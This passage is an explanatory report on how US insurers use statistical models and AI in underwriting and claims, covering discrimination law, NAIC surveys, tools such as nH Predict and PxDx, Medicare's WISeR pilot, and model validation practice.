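# Overseeing AI in insurance underwriting and claims decisions

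## What insurers decide and which rules apply

Insurance is a contract under which a company bears the cost of a possible loss, such as a house fire or an operation, in return for a regular payment called a premium. An insurer makes two main kinds of decision about a person. In underwriting, it decides whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, including the price class. In claims adjudication, it decides whether to pay a claim and how much. Employees long made these decisions using rate tables and manuals. Insurers in the United States now use statistical models and artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work, and state regulators, federal agencies and courts all have some authority over the results.

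### One applicant and one claim

A woman buying a house needs home insurance before her bank will lend to her, so she applies for a policy. The insurer checks her description of the building, perhaps against photographs of the roof, and buys outside data such as a consumer score. It may then refuse her, or accept her only with a higher deductible (the part of a loss that she must pay herself). If it accepts her, it puts her in a price class, and a worse class means she pays more every year. At renewal, the insurer can repeat these steps and drop her. Each of these outcomes is an adverse decision, meaning a refusal, reduction, termination or materially worse price or term for the consumer.

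Later she needs a knee operation. Her employer's health plan requires prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve the treatment before the surgeon gives it. The insurer assesses whether the operation is medically necessary through utilization review, which can happen before, during or after treatment. It may reject the operation, or approve it and then stop paying for rehabilitation a week earlier than the surgeon advised. Once the hospital sends its bill, adjudication begins. The insurer confirms that the plan covered her on the day of the operation, compares the billing codes with the medical record and looks for signs of fraud. It can deny the claim, reduce it or refer it to investigators. If it pays, it may still pay less than the policy promises.

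A customer will probably get a letter if her insurer refuses to cover an operation, but she may never learn that a score put her in a more expensive price class. Fewer than 10% of home insurers give consumers more information about the data they use than the law requires, according to Gaffney (2023), *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, a memo on a survey by ten states.

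### Fair and unfair differences

Because an insurer cannot know which houses will burn, it sorts them into groups with similar risks and charges each group roughly what it expects that group to cost. Insurers call this risk classification. Suppose that a wooden house burns once in 200 years and a brick one once in 400, and that every fire costs $200,000. The expected yearly cost is $1,000 for the wooden house and $500 for the brick one. An insurer that charges everybody $750 will lose the owners of brick houses to a rival that offers them $550, and will keep insuring the wooden houses at a loss.

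The law lets insurers treat people differently mainly because people differ in risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman* (2024) that all states permit pricing and underwriting by risk, and many require it. State law forbids unfair discrimination, which in the actuarial sense means charging two people in the same risk group different prices when their expected losses don't explain the difference.

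Under civil-rights law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. In housing cases, a disparate-impact claim has three steps. The plaintiff first shows the unequal effect. The defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

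A practice can pass the first two tests and still face a challenge under the third. For example, an insurer might add a surcharge for roofs over 20 years old. Old roofs lead to larger losses, so the surcharge is actuarially fair. The insurer never looks at race, so there is no disparate treatment. But if Black homeowners are more likely to have old roofs, they will pay the surcharge more often. The case may then depend on whether inspecting the roof's condition would predict losses just as well with a smaller racial gap.

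Insurers have argued for decades that this theory conflicts with the nature of insurance. A federal appeals court expressed their objection in 1992: "Risk discrimination is not race discrimination." In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) replied, in half a page, that insurers could defend their practices at the second step. A judge found that explanation inadequate in 2014 and sent the matter back to HUD. In 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted a much fuller explanation and refused to order an exemption for risk-based practices, without ruling that any particular practice was unlawful. The court also observed that marketing, claims processing and payment involve no actuarial decision-making. An insurer whose AI model selects claims for slower handling will therefore find it harder to argue that it is only pricing risk.

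Race can affect the output of a model that has no race field if the model uses a proxy, which is a variable that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. A home address is one example. Many American neighborhoods remain segregated, so an address allows a fair guess at a person's race. Health insurers use such guesses when they test their own models. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), 32 of 84 insurers reported that they infer protected traits by statistical methods. For race, they most often cited Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which estimates race from a person's names and address. A pricing model that uses the address for an innocent purpose, such as measuring the distance to a fire hydrant, may take in some of the same information.

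Most states stop at the actuarial definition of unfair discrimination, while Colorado's statute adds a test based on outcomes for protected groups.

### Who regulates what

Insurance is regulated mostly by the states. Each has a regulator, usually an insurance commissioner, and the commissioners set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law, protects this arrangement by barring courts from reading a general federal statute in a way that impairs a state's insurance law. Where an insurer must get its rates approved by a regulator, the filed-rate doctrine also bars courts from revising them afterwards.

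Home insurance is also subject to federal housing law, because mortgage lenders require insurance and most buyers need a mortgage. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in housing, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the act allows disparate-impact claims. How far those claims reach insurers depends partly on state law. In one case, a federal appeals court held that such claims could generally proceed against insurers, then asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Texas law permitted the disputed practice. The Texas court answered in 2011 that it did, which ended the federal claim. The same practice could be open to challenge in a state whose law doesn't address it.

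Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact. The Transportation Department, for example, rescinded part of its civil-rights regulations in June 2026, though that rule did not concern insurance, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September with guidance that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable, including in housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the guidance. Even if an agency withdraws its rule or stops bringing cases, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims because the agency cannot undo the Supreme Court's reading of the statute.

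The rules for health coverage depend on the type of plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs private employers' health plans. State insurance law still applies to an insurer that sells the employer a policy, but it mostly does not apply when the employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer only to administer them. Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that provide Medicare benefits under contract with the US government, follows federal rules on coverage and appeals, and states regulate little beyond licensing and solvency.

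This division determines what the woman with the bad knee can recover for a wrongful refusal. If she had bought her own policy, she could complain to the state insurance department, and in many states she could sue the insurer for bad faith and seek damages for the harm the refusal caused. But her plan comes from a private employer, so ERISA preempts most state-law claims and generally limits her to the benefit itself. Courts also usually expect her to exhaust the plan's own appeals before she sues. If she lost her job while she waited, winning would get her the cost of the operation but normally nothing for the lost job. In a Medicare Advantage plan, she would go through a federal appeals process instead. For her home policy, she can complain to the state regulator, and if she suspects a racial pattern, the Fair Housing Act may give her a claim that it does not give a driver with the same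 complaint about car insurance.

### How widely insurers use AI

The best evidence comes from four surveys of auto, home, life and health insurers that groups of states conducted through the NAIC. The states used their examination powers and surveyed mainly larger companies; the home survey, for instance, covered insurers with at least $50 million in national homeowners premiums. The table takes its totals from the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page updated in April 2026, and its breakdown by use from *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026). The prior authorization figure comes from the NAIC's full health report, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. All percentages are shares of the insurers that responded, and they count insurers that were only planning or exploring a use as well as those that already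 had one.

| | Auto | Home | Life | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report issued | Dec. 2022 | Aug. 2023 | Dec. 2023 | May 2025 |
| Insurers answering | 193 | 194 | 161 | 93 |
| Any AI | 88% | 70% | 58% | 92% |
| Claims | 80% | 60% | – | 54% |
| Fraud detection | 58% | 55% | – | 65% |
| Pricing | 40% | 46% | – | 63% |
| Underwriting | 31% | 62% | – | – |
| Prior authorization | – | – | – | 67% |

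The life column has gaps because the published figures for each use are inconsistent. Cole and colleagues list 121 life insurers under underwriting, but only 94 life insurers reported using AI or planning to. The 121 appears to be a count of models. Gaffney (2023) counts companies in *2023 Life Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. Of the 161 companies, 29 used models to approve or deny applications automatically, and 29 used them to assign a risk class.

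The four totals also don't measure quite the same thing. The life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, the regression formulas that insurers have used in pricing for decades, as AI, but the auto and home surveys did not. Life insurers reported the least AI even though their survey used the broader definition. An auto insurer that prices with an ordinary regression formula and has no plans for anything newer would count as a non-user.

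Actual use was lower than the figures in the table. Among home insurers, Gaffney found 54% using AI in claims at the time of the survey, 47% in underwriting and 35% in rating. The models' uses also varied considerably. Fifty auto insurers used AI to help determine the settlement amount, compared with two home insurers. In home underwriting, the main uses included denials, either automatic or with a model's output as one input. About half of the underwriting models ran as automation.

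In health insurance, 84% of companies already used AI for something. Of the 76 that sold individual policies, 52 used, planned or were exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 29 of them had it in production. For denying requests, the figures were nine and four. The NAIC report's summary overstates this as "12% of companies use AI" for denials, since five of the nine were still at the research stage. But AI can influence denials without issuing them. One insurer described a model that either approves a request or passes it to a human reviewer, which determines which patients face a possible denial.

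The health survey also has a large gap because it covered insured major medical and student plans but left out Medicare Advantage and the employer plans that insurers only administer. State regulators have the least power over the plans it left out.

No newer NAIC survey had appeared by the April 2026 update. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports a Moody's Ratings finding that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations. In Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, the insurance lawyer Scott Kosnoff said that insurers use AI for underwriting, pricing, claims evaluation and fraud detection. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best gave regulators a more cautious account in August, according to the minutes in NAIC (2026). He said companies typically tell him that they do not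 use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. He sees AI used mostly to turn unstructured documents into structured data and to summarize claims for adjusters, while systems that act on their own are still largely in early pilots. His account is based on conversations, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data. Given what home and life insurers had told their regulators three years earlier, companies that deny using AI for underwriting are probably defining AI narrowly.

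### Two kinds of error

Whoever oversees these systems has to catch two kinds of error. One is a wrong decision about an individual, such as an insurer refusing a knee operation that the plan covers. The other is an unjustified pattern across a group, such as a surcharge that falls mainly on Black homeowners when another rule would predict losses just as well.

A check that finds errors can miss unfair discrimination, and vice versa. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims in every racial group. Comparing the groups will show no difference, yet 500 of every 10,000 people with valid claims go without money the insurer owes them. A comparison of groups can reveal the problem with the roof surcharge, but a reviewer who checks files one at a time will find no mistakes if the insurer applies the surcharge exactly as its rules require. Humphreys reports that 69 of the 84 companies in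 the health survey documented the accuracy of their models' outcomes, while 53 documented unfair discrimination.

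## How the systems in use score applicants and claims

Most of these systems produce a number, and the insurer chooses the rule that turns it into a decision. A pricing model estimates the yearly losses on a house, and the insurer's rating plan converts the estimate into a premium. A claims model may estimate the chance that staff would approve a request, and the insurer sets a cut-off score above which it approves requests without staff review, so errors can come from either the estimate or the cut-off.

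### Pricing a policy

A generalized linear model (GLM), the regression formula long standard in pricing, starts from a table of past policies. Each row lists the features of one house and what the insurer paid out on it. The software finds the weight for each feature that best fits those losses. Actuaries usually set up the model so that the weights multiply:

expected loss = base amount × factor for feature 1 × factor for feature 2 × …

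An insurer might start with an expected loss of $500 a year for a brick house with a new roof. If the factor is 2 for wood and 1.2 for a roof over 20 years old, a wooden house with an old roof has an expected loss of $500 × 2 × 1.2, or $1,200 a year. The insurer adds expenses and profit to get the premium. A regulator can read the factors off a page and ask why an old roof raises the expected loss by 20%. But the same 20% applies to every old roof unless an actuary thinks to add an exception.

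Boosted trees pick up such exceptions from the data. A decision tree sorts policies with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the roof is over 20 years old and whether the house is in hail country. The first small tree gives a rough prediction. The next predicts the first one's errors, and the program adds part of that correction to the prediction. It repeats this step hundreds of times. If old roofs raise losses by 40% in hail country and hardly at all elsewhere, the trees will reflect that without an analyst having to specify it. But the model no longer has a single roof factor, because the roof's effect on the price depends on the house's other features. Some insurers therefore use trees only to search for patterns, which their actuaries then write into a GLM. The flexibility of trees also makes it easier for a model to combine several variables that look harmless individually into a proxy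 for race.

Both methods lack evidence on whether the insurer was right to refuse an applicant, because the table can't show whether that person would have filed a claim if insured.

### Scores from outside data

Some inputs are the output of another company's model. To make a credit-based insurance score, a vendor takes payment history, debts, the age of accounts and recent loan applications from a credit report and weights them by how well they have predicted insurance losses. A lender's score, by contrast, predicts missed payments. The insurer receives one number and uses it as a rating factor or a condition of eligibility. A mistake in the credit file can therefore raise the price of home insurance even if nothing about the house has changed.

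Telematics scores are based on how a person drives. A phone app or a device in the car records speed, hard braking, mileage, time of day and sometimes phone handling. The vendor's software turns data from thousands of trips into a score, which the insurer uses to apply a discount or surcharge, often at renewal. The sensor records a hard brake but usually not the reason for it, such as a child running into the road. Because time of day can affect the score, a nurse who works nights may score worse than an office worker who drives equally well.

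Vendors buy aerial or satellite photographs of homes. An image-recognition model, trained on roof images that people have labeled, rates the roof's condition and marks overhanging trees or debris. The insurer's underwriter may then order an inspection, or an automated rule may put the policy on a list for non-renewal. Moss, shadows and solar panels can cause the model to misjudge a roof, and a photograph taken in spring will not show a roof replaced in June.

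Accelerated life underwriting uses data in place of a medical examination, so the insurer doesn't have to wait weeks for blood tests and doctors' records. A model combines the applicant's answers with prescription histories, driving records, records of earlier insurance applications and sometimes a credit-based mortality score. It predicts either the risk of death or the price class that a full examination would have produced. Applicants with good scores get an offer within minutes or days, and the insurer sends most others to a human underwriter for the usual tests. A model that predicts price classes can be built quickly from past underwriters' decisions, but it copies their errors. To build one that predicts deaths, developers have to wait many years until enough people have died.

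### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Claims systems address the narrower question of whether the plan covers this care for this patient. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in May 2020, and Humana has used the company since 2017. The tool deals mainly with care in skilled nursing facilities, where patients get daily nursing or rehabilitation after leaving the hospital.

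Plaintiffs in a suit against Humana allege that nH Predict uses a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function to compare her with similar past patients, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the outputs, which include an estimated length of stay, the likely functional gains, the intensity of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital, the help the patient will need at discharge and where similar patients went next.

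The plaintiffs say that Humana lets the estimate replace doctors' recommendations and disciplines employees who depart from it. A parallel suit accuses UnitedHealth of using it in place of physicians. The courts have not yet tested these allegations. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says that the roughly 1,500 care coordinators who review continuing stays, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, use the estimate to plan discharges and to help set the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only a physician can deny coverage, and the company says that the physicians do not rely on nH Predict.

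*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a case that fits both accounts. A patient entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019. The tool appears to have projected 16.6 days of care from the experience of similar patients, and according to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. This could have happened because the forecast was a cut-off, or because it only set the review date and a physician then judged that the patient was ready to leave. To tell the two accounts apart, an investigator would need many cases, including patients who needed more time than the forecast allowed.

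Even if UnitedHealth's account is right, the forecast affects when a patient first faces a possible denial. It also does not establish whether this person still needs daily skilled care that only such a facility can practically provide, which is Medicare's test for coverage. If half of similar patients went home by day 17, the other half stayed longer. If insurers cut some of those earlier stays short, the forecast will treat the shortened stays as normal.

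The evidence conflicts on whether naviHealth also used the tool to decide who got into a facility. Notes to a January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement." UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied the algorithm decided admissions. The company said in its 2026 court filing that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they used it for some part of it before then.

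### PxDx and matching codes

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," compares two codes on every bill, one for what the doctor did and one for why. It checks the pair against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that procedure. Suppose the list accepts a vitamin D test for osteoporosis but not for fatigue. A bill that pairs the test with fatigue goes, in a batch with other mismatches, to a Cigna doctor, who can deny the whole batch on medical grounds without opening a patient's file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (recounted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

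Cigna replies that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm." The claim about AI is fair, since a list of code pairs doesn't have to learn from data, but a fixed rule that a computer applies to every bill is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Cigna also stresses that the check covers common, relatively low-cost services, that it runs only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. So PxDx doesn't stop anybody from getting a test, though some patients may find out afterwards that they owe money for it. Cigna has also submitted evidence that three of the people suing it did not have their claims denied through PxDx.

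The method's accuracy depends on the list and on the codes. A doctor who suspects osteoporosis but enters the code for fatigue will trigger a denial even if her notes justify the test. An error in the list is worse, because it affects every matching claim until somebody corrects it.

### Choosing which claims get a closer look

Many systems only sort claims into a fast lane and a slow one, without ever proposing a denial. A fraud screen uses billing codes, dates, the provider's history and links between claimants. Some screens apply fixed rules, such as flagging a therapist who bills for 30 hours in a day. Others use models trained on past fraud cases or look for unusual patterns. Claims with high scores go to investigators. Investigators find fraud only where they look, so a model trained on their cases will tend to send them back to the same kinds of people. A complexity screen in auto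 or home insurance uses details such as injuries, photographs and repair estimates to route small claims to quick payment and difficult ones to senior adjusters. A claimant in the slow lane may wait for months without a decision she can appeal.

In 2021, UnitedHealthcare considered a model for sorting prior authorization requests. According to the Senate subcommittee, the model either approved a request automatically or "force pended" it, setting it aside for staff review. Its weights included the service's existing denial rate, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money saved by automating an approval. In early tests, staff worked faster and denied more requests. The company said this was because they found contrary evidence that the original review had missed, which may be true. But the weight on past denial rates also means that services UnitedHealthcare often denied in the past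 keep getting scrutiny.

CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, left a clearer record of how an insurer picks the cut-off. In 2019 it tested a model that predicted the probability that staff would approve an inpatient admission. The stricter of two settings would automatically approve a request only when the labor saved was worth more than the expected cost of wrong approvals, while the looser one would keep approving requests until the two were equal. On nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, the stricter setting had a "mistake" rate of 1.5% and saved about $3.6 million net. The looser one had a rate of 2.1% and lost more than $400,000.

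A "mistake" in this test meant an approval that CVS staff thought they should have denied. Wrongful denials were not counted, so the company was tuning the model to avoid only one kind of error. Later CVS figures, which cover all its lines of business, explain why. In 2022 it estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in administration, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each.

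### Denial rates before and after automation

The subcommittee collected the rates at which the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied prior authorization requests for post-acute care, meaning care in a facility after a hospital stay, for 2019 to 2022. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals take patients with complex needs. The combined rates for Humana and CVS in the table are averages weighted by the number of requests for each facility type.

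| Initial denials | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UnitedHealthcare, combined** | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| **Humana, combined** | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
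| Inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| **CVS, combined** | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's sharp rise was not visible in its overall denial rate, which moved only from 7.3% to 7.6%. During these years the company was testing automated review and moving post-acute care to naviHealth, but the figures are not enough to show that the algorithm caused the denials.

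It is unclear which years count as the period before naviHealth managed post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare. The subcommittee treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year in that role, while UnitedHealth dates the first such services to July 2019. The scope of nH Predict's use is also disputed. UnitedHealth states that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care. Based on the subcommittee's counts, UnitedHealthcare denied about 52,000 more post-acute requests in 2022 than in 2019, and roughly 40% of the increase came from those two types of facility. If the company's statement also holds for 2022, something other than nH Predict caused a large part of the increase.

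The other two insurers show further problems with the method. Humana suspended prior authorization in some places during the pandemic, which changed the mix of requests. Its denial rate for long-term acute care rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, but the 2022 rate was only four percentage points higher than the 2019 rate. The subcommittee links the increase to training sessions that stressed cost and has found no evidence so far that predictive tools caused it. CVS's combined denial rate barely changed, but the number of requests it reviewed grew by 57.5%, while enrollment grew by about 40%. Its denials therefore rose from about 36,000 to 61,000 a year.

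A denial rate does not show how many denials were wrong. The rate would also rise if an insurer that had been paying for unnecessary stays began to check properly. Isolating the effect of a new review system requires a comparison with similar patients whose insurer did not adopt it at the same time.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A federal experiment now allows that kind of comparison. Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS's request for applications set out two three-year periods, ending on December 31, 2031. According to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, Genzeon reviews requests in New Jersey, Innovaccer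 in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona, while Cohere Health and Humata Health cover Texas and Oklahoma between them.

WISeR began with 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot leaves out emergency care and services that would be unsafe to delay. The doctor submits the procedure and diagnosis codes along with visit notes, test results and treatment history. The vendor compares this information with Medicare's existing coverage rules, normally within three days, and either provisionally approves the request or issues a "non-affirmation." A human clinician must review every non-affirmation. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like. They can also skip the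 request, in which case the vendor reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

Vendors in the WISeR model earn money when Medicare doesn't pay for a service. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a non-affirmation starts from the average regional cost of the service. CMS then applies a discount, the vendor's percentage share and a quality adjustment. If $1,000 remains after the discount and the vendor's share is 10%, a non-affirmation earns the vendor $100 before the quality adjustment, while an approval earns nothing. CMS pays only once per patient for each service, makes the vendor bear the cost of resubmissions, and withholds or takes back the payment if the decision is later overturned.

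The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found in CMS's reporting guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In the example, a vendor with the worst scores would still get $90 for a denial. The quality adjustment makes careless denials slightly less profitable, but it can't make them less profitable than approvals. The main deterrents are reversals, which require a doctor or patient to keep contesting the denial, and CMS's power to withhold payment or remove a vendor.

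EFF obtained the records through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit it filed in March 2026. About 1,000 pages that it published in September show that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until the software was. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among possible later additions.

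More records followed in October. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter had sent no letters at all, Virtix had sent blank or incomplete ones, and Innovaccer's portal had missed an extended deadline. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start. The letters show that CMS was monitoring the vendors, but they do not cover what happened to individual patients, for which there are only scattered accounts. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors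 and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous."

The best measurement of WISeR's effect is a *JAMA* study by researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University, summarized in Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The researchers used a database of more than 300 million patient records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Epidural injections fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but then dropped showed no decline, so a general change in medical practice in those states is unlikely to explain the results. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because clinics learned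 the prior-authorization procedure.

This is much stronger evidence than the Senate's before-and-after figures, but it measures prior authorization as a whole, not the AI inside it. Some of the early decline may have come from paperwork and missing letters. The researchers also could not tell whether the injections patients lost were useless or needed. Savings are harder to credit to WISeR because, as KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* points out, a nationwide price change also took effect in January 2026, and CMS expects it to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

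WISeR's future is uncertain. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but the Senate declined in July to take up a repeal. The stopgap law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Language models that read the file

Much of what a doctor submits is free text, which older scoring models could not use well. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can turn these documents into a draft decision. The software first converts faxes and scans into text and splits the coverage rule into separate conditions, such as that the patient tried physical therapy before asking for an injection. For each condition, the LLM searches for a supporting passage and marks the condition as met, unmet or undocumented. It then drafts a summary or a letter. An insurer can approve requests that meet every condition and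 send the rest, with the draft, to a nurse or doctor.

Insurers seem to use LLMs mostly for extracting and summarizing information, which matches what AM Best's Edin Imsirovic told regulators. Tools for similar work predate the current models. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved one that pointed reviewers to the important evidence in a file. In testing, it saved six to ten minutes per request.

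An LLM can invent a fact or miss one. A reviewer can catch an invented course of therapy by clicking through to the passage cited for it, but she will find a real one that the model overlooked on page 80 only by reading the file herself, because the draft doesn't mention it.

WISeR should be the best source of 2026 evidence on how often such errors happen, but it has produced very little so far. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the vendors' technology for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (invented facts). EFF's September account of the records describes delays and denials but includes no test results, and EFF notes that little is known about the systems themselves. CMS scores vendors on the accuracy of their final determinations, so a vendor could score well either because its model reads files correctly or because its clinicians catch the model's mistakes.

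A single accuracy figure would not be enough to judge the model either. If 900 of 1,000 requests meet the coverage rules, software that approves everything, as Innovaccer planned to do at launch, is right 90% of the time. A model that correctly approves 855 of the 900 and correctly flags 90 of the other 100 is right 94.5% of the time, but 45 of the 135 requests it flags, a third, are for care that Medicare should cover. Whether those patients get their treatment depends on what the clinician does with the flag.

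## Validating and monitoring models in actuarial practice

Insurers can look for such errors before a model handles real claims and while it is in use. Validation means checking whether a model works well enough for its intended use. Insurers usually make validation part of a longer cycle for controlling model risk, which is the risk of harm or loss from a model that is wrong or misused. They borrowed much of this cycle from banks.

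### From inventory to retirement

Suppose a home insurer wants to replace its old pricing formula with boosted trees. The department that will use the model is called its owner. The owner first adds the model to the inventory, a register of the models that the company is building or using, because an unregistered model can miss every later check. The entry gives the model's purpose, version and data sources.

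A model-risk team then assigns the model to a risk tier. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in April 2026, ties the amount of oversight to materiality, meaning how much business depends on the model's output and what that output is used for. A model that prices every home policy belongs in the top tier, while one that forecasts call-center traffic probably belongs near the bottom. The team records its reasons because the tier determines how thorough the later steps will be.

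The developers document the model as they build it, including the alternatives they rejected and the weaknesses they know of. An outside expert should be able to judge the model from this documentation. The developers also reconcile the recorded losses with the company's accounts, remove duplicates, and decide how to treat missing values and extreme events, such as a year of catastrophic hail. They log what they find and change during these checks.

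Validators who did not build the model review it next. The Federal Reserve calls their work "effective challenge" and expects them to have enough expertise and independence to find faults, and enough standing to get them fixed. They question the design, rerun the tests, compare predictions with real outcomes and sometimes build a simpler model as a benchmark. Their report lists the faults and who must fix them. A committee of senior managers then approves the model, rejects it or attaches conditions, and records the decision in its minutes.

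Once the model is live, the owner compares its predictions with actual results, perhaps every quarter, and files a monitoring report. If the gap exceeds a limit agreed in advance, the owner investigates. Under change control, anyone who wants to alter the model files a request, tests the change and gets a second person to sign off on the new version. Change control should also cover cut-off scores, because an insurer that raises the score a request needs for automatic approval can send thousands more patients to review without changing the model. When the insurer retires the model, the owner cuts off access but archives the last version with its data, because customers may dispute its decisions years later. Internal auditors check that all these steps took place, but they normally don't repeat the validation.

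The Federal Reserve accepts that a model may be used before validation is finished if the business need is urgent, and it recommends limiting the model's use in the meantime. Innovaccer set such a limit when it planned to approve every WISeR request until its software was ready. The plan meant that Medicare would pay for any care that a review would have rejected, but holding every request instead would have delayed patients' care.

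### What insurers took from the banks

Most of this cycle comes from SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sent to banks in 2011. Although meant for banks, it gave insurers a ready-made procedure. The agencies also told banks to review each model at least once a year.

The April 2026 guidance, known as SR 26-2, is looser. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes it as replacing most of SR 11-7 with an approach based on materiality. Banks now decide how often to validate each model. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. An insurer that presents SR 26-2 as its benchmark is therefore following guidance that banks themselves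 may depart from. Colorado, by contrast, legally requires some insurers that use outside consumer data to keep model inventories, control model versions and monitor their models, as the Casualty Actuarial Society explains.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which includes LLMs, or agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve explains that both are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI, so it would apply if a bank used boosted trees or a statistical forecast like nH Predict's, but not if it used an LLM to draft a denial letter. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools still fall under the general expectations for risk management at banks. According to CRA in July, the regulators were still planning to request information on how banks use these tools.

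The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them, and Cigna's PxDx is probably a system of this kind. An insurer that copied the scope word for word could leave both a list of code pairs and a language model off its validation schedule, even though either can contribute directly to a denial.

SR 26-2 defines model risk as "adverse financial consequences" from models. An insurer that adopts this definition may not count a wrongful denial that nobody contests as a loss, because the denial saves it money. To make validators look for such denials, the insurer has to include harm to patients and policyholders in its own definition.

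### Professional standards for actuaries

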